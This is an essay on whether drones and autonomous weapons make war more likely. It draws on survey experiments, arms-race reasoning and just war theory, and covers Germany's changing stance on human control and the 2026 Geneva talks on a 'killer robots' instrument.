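The claim that drones make war more likely assumes that people support an attack more readily if a drone carries it out, and that leaders act on this support. It does not depend on who owns more drones. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, used surveys and war games to study both assumptions for his book *The Remote Revolution*.

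In one experiment he described a plan to destroy a rival state's chemical weapons facility to 78 American officers. He randomly varied only whether ground troops, a crewed bomber or drones would carry it out. All the officers read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and a 50 percent chance of an enemy attack on the American force. In a later experiment with 1,609 American adults, he also varied whether success was likely or unlikely.

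| Force used | Officers who would launch | Public approval, success unlikely | Public approval, success likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 31% | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 63% | 40% | 77% |

Each group of officers had only 25 to 27 members, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 8 and 63 percent is too large to dismiss as chance. Among the public, replacing ground troops with drones raised approval by about 24 percentage points, while a good chance of success raised it by about 37 points for both drones and ground troops. The threshold effect is therefore real in these surveys, but the chance of success matters more. In an earlier survey, 303 members of the public said whether they would launch the attack themselves, and their answers did not differ significantly between the three forces.

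The survey also asked about a single raid, so it cannot reproduce the casualty trap, which develops over months or years. The war game has a different limitation. Lin-Greenberg asked seven teams to fly a reconnaissance mission along a hostile border. Six sent only a drone, and the seventh sent a drone and a crewed aircraft. This shows a strong preference for drones over crewed aircraft, but the teams could not choose to skip the mission.

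In surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, respondents favoured drone strikes over traditional military operations, as Americans do. Their support fell when the questions raised ethical and moral concerns, which gives some basis for Sauer and Schörnig's hope that public debate could restrain governments.

Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones widen the range of situations in which leaders use force, but he finds that states are less likely to retaliate when they lose a machine than when they lose a person, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would probably have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. Sauer and Schörnig paid little attention to the possibility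 that drones might cause more clashes but fewer large wars.

His evidence comes mainly from crises between states that had not yet gone to war. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue that drones are making wars already under way longer, deadlier and harder to resolve, and outside intervention more likely.

The RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, submitted in 2023 and published in July 2026, examines autonomous weapons with a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. Each side chooses its best move given what it expects the other to do. Robots can make war more likely by improving the chance of success (a higher p in the inequality above), lowering the economic cost (a lower M) or raising the political benefit of fighting (a higher B). None of these changes is certain, and each would increase the incentive to attack only marginally.

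The model also includes the defender, whom the simple inequality leaves out. If new technology improves America's chances of winning and makes it cheaper to mobilise, America's promise to protect the third country becomes more credible and may deter an attack. The same kind of weapon can make war more or less likely, depending on who gains more from it. In the dissertation, robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention, and moral arguments had the most influence. This result is compatible with the idea that casualty aversion matters less in autocracies, but cannot confirm it without a democratic comparison group.

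### Autocracies and a war for survival

The theory predicts that demand for drones will be strongest in democracies that fight wars of choice. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, and Sauer and Schörnig expect any democratic public to tolerate heavy losses in such a war. Yet Ukraine has come to use far more drones than any Western intervention did.

Scarcity is the most likely reason. Even a country whose public accepts many deaths cannot quickly replace trained soldiers, and a cheap drone that destroys a tank saves both soldiers and artillery shells. In Ukraine, the ordinary military wish to preserve soldiers has been enough to create enormous demand for drones, without the fear of voters that is central to the theory.

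Russia has a similar motive. According to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, its military wants unmanned systems to replace soldiers and reduce its losses and its need for manpower. Public support for autonomous weapons is not confined to democracies either. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found more support in China than in the United States, Germany or Brazil. Many governments also use drones for purposes that have little to do with Western interventions. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* lists 15 states that have carried out strikes with large armed drones inside their own borders, more than have done so abroad.

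Casualty aversion can still explain why a democracy prefers drones in a distant war that its voters only half support. It is a poor explanation for worldwide demand, since states that need soldiers, fear rebels or can buy a cheap weapon have other reasons to want drones. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asked whether war would become "costless" in human terms or continue to require human sacrifice. Machines have not made war bloodless for the states that use them most. In Ukraine, both armies have enormous numbers of drones and are still losing soldiers.

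## From armed drones to autonomous weapons and military AI, 2013 to 2026

In early 2013 Germany was debating whether to buy armed drones, and its defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, had called weapons "ethically neutral". Schörnig (2013), in *Vom Ende her denken!* ("Think from the end!"), partly agreed with him, because existing drones were no less accurate than other weapons and were legal in a lawful armed conflict. Many people felt uneasy about killing from a great distance, but Schörnig expected the ethical debate to fade. Soldiers had once objected to long-range artillery too, and had shunned snipers on their own side as late as the Vietnam War.

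Schörnig was more worried about the weapons that would follow. He thought that if automation continued, machines would eventually choose whom to kill, which would fundamentally change the ethical judgment. The Pentagon and the German defence ministry both promised that a human would always make the final decision. He thought they would very probably abandon this promise at the first rumours that another state was seeking a military advantage through autonomy.

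### Why a rumour might be enough

Specialists describe human control by the person's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on the subject classes the last two as autonomous weapons. Under this definition people are supervisors at best and spectators at worst, as Koch and Schörnig, in *Autonome Drohnen*, a 2017 article, pointed out. (Bernhard Koch is an ethicist at the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg.)

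Pressure to fire faster gradually removes people from the decision to attack. Suppose two opposing weapons each need four seconds to detect the other and fire, and an operator's approval adds six. A weapon that needs approval takes ten seconds and loses to one that doesn't. Its owner could move the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop", so that the weapon fires unless the operator stops it within two seconds. This cuts the total to six seconds, but that is still slower than four, and two seconds is hardly enough to look at the target. The owner will be tempted to shorten the veto period further, until the operator has no real influence.

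This pressure is strong in missile defence or a fight between drone swarms, but weak for a Reaper crew that watches a house for hours and can choose when to fire.

Speed explains why a state would react to a rival's autonomous weapon, but Schörnig made the stronger claim that a mere rumour of one would be enough. He called this the classic logic of arms races and did not model it. A small invented example shows when his claim holds. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for one's own side.

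| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Own side keeps human approval | 3 | −10 |
| Own side automates | 2 | 1 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome here, and automating alone is slightly worse because such weapons can cause accidents. The worst outcome by far is to wait for human approval when the rival does not. If q is the probability that the rival automates, restraint is the better choice only while

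3(1 − q) − 10q > 2(1 − q) + q

So q must be below 1/12, or about 8 percent. A rumour could easily push a general staff's estimate above that, and reliable inspections could bring it back down. But if automating alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each side would automate regardless of what it believed about the other, and inspections would help only if cheating also carried a penalty.

### Can a machine obey the laws of war?

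The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the idea that handing human decisions to machines might not be bad if machines could fight more lawfully than people. He argues that a robot does not panic or take revenge, and that it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it doesn't need to protect its own life. In his 2013 lecture, Schörnig summed up Arkin's hope as robots acting "more human than humans".

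The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a co-founder of ICRAC, replies that machines cannot make the judgments that the laws of war require. Software may recognise a tank, but it is much harder to tell a guerrilla from a farmer with a rifle, or to see that a soldier is trying to surrender. There is also no common unit for weighing civilian harm against military gain.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Arkin compares today's soldiers with robots that engineers might build one day, while Sharkey judges what machines can do now. Koch and Schörnig agreed with Sharkey about the technology of 2017 but thought it might improve enough to comply with the law. An objection based only on technical shortcomings would then no longer hold.

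In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it is wrong to use a weapon if no person can fairly be held responsible for its actions. Better software does not remove this objection. An autonomous weapon might, for example, kill soldiers who are surrendering, although nobody ordered or foresaw it. The programmer may have warned that the system could make mistakes, the commander could not have predicted this one, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Others call this problem the responsibility gap.

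Koch and Schörnig were not fully convinced. They noted that a defender of the weapons could ask why it matters to have someone to blame for a death that the machine would have prevented. They also argued that societies partly create responsibility through law, so states might agree on who should bear it. Such an agreement would work better for compensation than for war crimes. A law can make a machine's owner pay for any damage, but a criminal court normally needs a person who intended the crime or knowingly accepted the risk.

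Germany has not settled who would be responsible if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians. Members of parliament asked the government about this in 2026. In its written reply, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the Bundesregierung said only that lawyers would have to assess each case individually.

### Two theories of just war

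Koch and Schörnig also found that different versions of just war theory, the philosophical study of when and how it is right to fight, have different implications for these weapons.

In the traditional version, which they associate with Michael Walzer, war is fought between political communities. Political leaders are to blame for starting an unjust war, but soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties, and may kill enemy soldiers as long as they follow the rules. A drone strike is therefore acceptable if there is an armed conflict and the attack respects the laws of war. By the same test, an autonomous weapon is acceptable if it can reliably identify enemy fighters and keep civilian harm proportionate.

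Revisionists such as Jeff McMahan reject this equality between soldiers. They start from individual self-defence, where a robber cannot claim to be defending himself when his victim fights back. Likewise, a soldier who joins an unjust war has no complaint if the other side attacks him. The defenders may still kill him only if he is an immediate threat and milder means would not stop him. This counts against drones, which can watch and kill but cannot arrest anyone. But some revisionists support drones, because a rightful defender does not have to accept extra danger and must keep the risk to bystanders low, which can favour a precise weapon fired from far away.

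Revisionists should be much stricter about autonomous weapons. They would require a robot to try to capture its target first, and Koch and Schörnig thought this applied all the more because a robot may not put its own "survival" ahead of other goals. Arkin uses the same fact to argue that robots could show more restraint than soldiers, but revisionists would require that restraint. An armed drone that can only fire or fly on could not meet this requirement, however good its target recognition was.

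Koch and Schörnig's own main objection, which did not depend on either theory, was that nobody knows what would happen if two autonomous weapon systems met. Each might react to the other in a cascade of attacks. They compared this with nuclear power, whose risks some people accept in return for cheap electricity. In their view, a danger that could destroy the basis of people's lives calls for precaution even if the benefits are large, because people who gain nothing would also suffer the damage. The argument is strongest for weapons that guard borders or nuclear forces and much weaker for a small drone that can attack one vehicle.

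### Software, verification and the case for a ban

In a 2013 lecture, Schörnig gave several reasons, one of them technical, why he thought disarmament "virtually impossible" for unmanned systems in general. An inspector can count missiles, but the most important abilities of an unmanned system may lie in its software. Depending on its program, the same aircraft can wait for approval or attack by itself, and its owner can load a different program after the inspector leaves. Armies also have good reason to keep the code secret, because a rival who reads it may learn how to defeat the weapon.

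Schörnig was also pessimistic about the politics. The machines offered quick benefits while the damage would come late (the "Keynes problem"), and states were already buying them. Even Germany, Australia and Canada, which had good records on arms control, wanted them. Campaigners could draw attention to civilian deaths, but Schörnig expected them to get caught up in technical disputes. They would also have to tell voters that protecting foreign civilians might put their own soldiers in more danger.

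As a fallback, he proposed a code of conduct for using unmanned systems, along with more research on their costs, their spread and their destabilising effects. Monitoring a code would not require counting or inspecting machines, because other states can often see whom a country attacks and where. A code is a sensible way to restrain campaigns like the CIA's in Pakistan, but it does less to preserve human control, because outsiders cannot tell whether a person or a program approved a strike.

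By 2017 he and Koch believed that the chance to regulate remotely steered drones had probably passed, but they were cautiously optimistic about lethal autonomous weapons and even thought a ban possible. No state was yet using fully autonomous weapons against people, many groups in society opposed such weapons, and no government was fighting hard against a ban. Schörnig had already argued in 2010, when he called for early limits, that it is easier to give up a weapon before armies depend on it.

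Success would depend on a definition that all the important states could accept and on a way to check compliance. Koch and Schörnig had no solution for checking compliance and repeated that software is much harder to inspect than hardware. Their optimism therefore rested on the political mood, which was already less favourable a year later. Russia called talk of a ban premature, and the United States argued that autonomous weapons might improve compliance with the law. Schörnig (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, reported both positions and nevertheless called for greater efforts to negotiate a ban. He wanted the industry representatives who had spoken out against such weapons to take part, because the diplomats needed their technical knowledge, and wrote that "it would be worth a try".

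### Beyond killer robots

The 2018 paper also describes dangers that a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove. Armed forces use computers long before anyone fires. For example, a German Sachsen-class frigate can track more than 1,000 airborne targets at once, at distances of up to 400 kilometres, which no crew could do by hand.

Schörnig described a vicious circle in which faster computers and networks speed up a battle, leaving commanders less time to decide and more data to consider. To keep up, they hand more tasks to computers, which speeds up the battle again. This can happen even if a human approves every shot, because the computer has already selected and interpreted the information that person sees.

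Having little time to decide is most dangerous in a crisis between armed rivals. If radar indicates an attack, officials with an hour to respond can look for other evidence or telephone the other side, but officials with two minutes may feel they must strike before they lose the ability to do so. Each side also knows that the other is under this pressure, which makes waiting even riskier. Schörnig pointed out that earlier arms control had tried to slow such processes down. He also warned that complex systems may behave unexpectedly under extreme conditions, when armies need them most, and that an enemy could manipulate them.

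He also thought AI could help arms control. It can search trade data for signs that a state is secretly building weapons of mass destruction, and improve the ground-penetrating radar that finds landmines. Faster and more accurate checks make cheating less attractive. But these uses all involve physical things such as shipments and mines. They don't solve the problem Schörnig had identified in 2013, because satellite pictures and customs records don't show whether a drone's software requires human permission to attack.

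Schörnig continued to work on both sides of the subject. His textbook chapter *Unmanned Systems* (Schörnig 2019) treated the "robotic revolution" as a challenge for arms control. He and his PRIF colleague Thomas Reinhold edited *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), whose subtitle calls machine learning "Janus-faced", or two-sided. He is also among the sixteen authors whom PRIF (2025) lists for the *CNTR Monitor 2025*, a yearbook on technology and arms control that focused on AI. PEASEC, a research group on technology and peace whose head co-wrote one chapter, lists the use of AI to verify agreements and the race for AI supremacy among the yearbook's themes. Schörnig's 2018 paper had already covered the use of AI for verification. With so many authors, the yearbook is weak evidence of what he now thinks.

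### What became of Germany's promise

In 2013 Schörnig thought it was only a matter of time before Germany bought armed drones. Bundestag committees did not approve missiles for the Heron TP drones that Germany leases from Israel until April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Germany kept its promise of human decision-making for longer. In 2020 the government told parliament that a human had to make the decision to use lethal force and bear responsibility for it. In September, Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, that the defence ministry now interprets this requirement more loosely. In their new AI concept, the armed forces write that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". The ministry confirmed to Eckert that weapons may act on their own in some circumstances and gave two examples.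 A ship's defences could destroy incoming missiles, drones or attack boats once a human had activated them. A weapon could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions, without further human action, to rescue soldiers who have been cut off.

The first example is mostly not new. Koch and Schörnig noted that ships already had defences with a fully automatic mode in 2017, although attack boats, unlike missiles, may have people on board. Suppressive fire is a bigger step because it is aimed at places where people are. The ministry's reason for letting the machine act alone is to save the army's own soldiers, as Schörnig's work on casualty aversion would suggest.

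The ministry insists that the decision to use force stays with a human, but it would not tell Eckert which steps of an attack a person must carry out. A human could therefore approve the mission while the machine picks the targets. The change is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 2020 statement also described humans as deciding on the deployment "as such", with its limits and conditions.

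The German government's reasons resemble those behind the arms race that Schörnig described. In its April reply to parliament, it called AI-supported weapons necessary for the country's defence. Asked whether mass purchases of loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it) could set off an arms race with Russia or China, the government answered that credible deterrence, including with such weapons, was essential. It still rejects fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and wants an international ban on them.

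Schörnig was therefore largely right about the direction, but rumours alone did not lead Germany to loosen the promise. It did so only after years of a major war in which both sides were using weapons with some autonomy. Reinhold, in *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security* (2026), writes that Ukraine has fitted commercial drones with AI and that Russia is experimenting with AI in its Shahed drones. One reason is faster reactions. The others are jamming, which can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and the wish to fly beyond radio range. A state may want autonomy even if its rival has none, because a jammer is enough to make a remotely steered drone useless. Schörnig's 2013 argument did not include this motive.

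The Bundestag's research service examined the case of a lost link in a study that it completed on 6 November 2026. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, quotes its main conclusions. Autonomous functions are not illegal in themselves, and no rule specifies which decisions a human must make. What counts is whether the attack complies with the laws of war. The study sets out conditions under which a weapon might continue after losing contact:

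- It attacks only a specific target that a human identified beforehand.
- It operates within a very small area and for a very short time.
- It switches itself off or returns to base when it reaches either limit.
- Its behaviour remains predictable even if a sensor fails.

A drone that loses its signal in the last seconds before hitting a chosen tank could meet these conditions, but one that searches a town for anything resembling a tank could not. Frank Sauer, Schörnig's co-author in 2012, told Wiegold that the German army's loitering munitions pose no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. An operator currently confirms the steps the software proposes.

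Those conditions would preserve much of what Schörnig wanted to protect, but they are an interpretation by parliamentary researchers and are not binding. In an earlier essay for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Sauer complained that Germany had no up-to-date, binding strategy for autonomy in weapons, and he thought it pointless to wait for the United Nations to provide direction. The lawyer Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, also finds the idea of human control too vague, but concludes that Germany should press hard for international rules.

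### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A formal group of experts took over in 2017. Money was so short that it met for only five days that year, and according to Koch and Schörnig, the delegates mostly repeated their earlier positions. Decisions require consensus, so any state developing the weapons can block a ban.

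On 21 November 2026 the treaty's 128 members agreed to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most states wanted a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were among those reluctant to accept one. Some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the members compromised on "elaborate". The mandate does not commit them to a treaty, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Wiegold wrote a few days later that the talks had failed, which is too strong because the members did agree on a mandate.

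According to the conference president, Julien Thoni, the next step is to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow under regulation. Germany already makes a similar distinction. Few commanders want a weapon they cannot control, so banning such weapons would be easier than agreeing on rules for weapons that attack on their own after a human has released them, and on a way to check that armies follow those rules.
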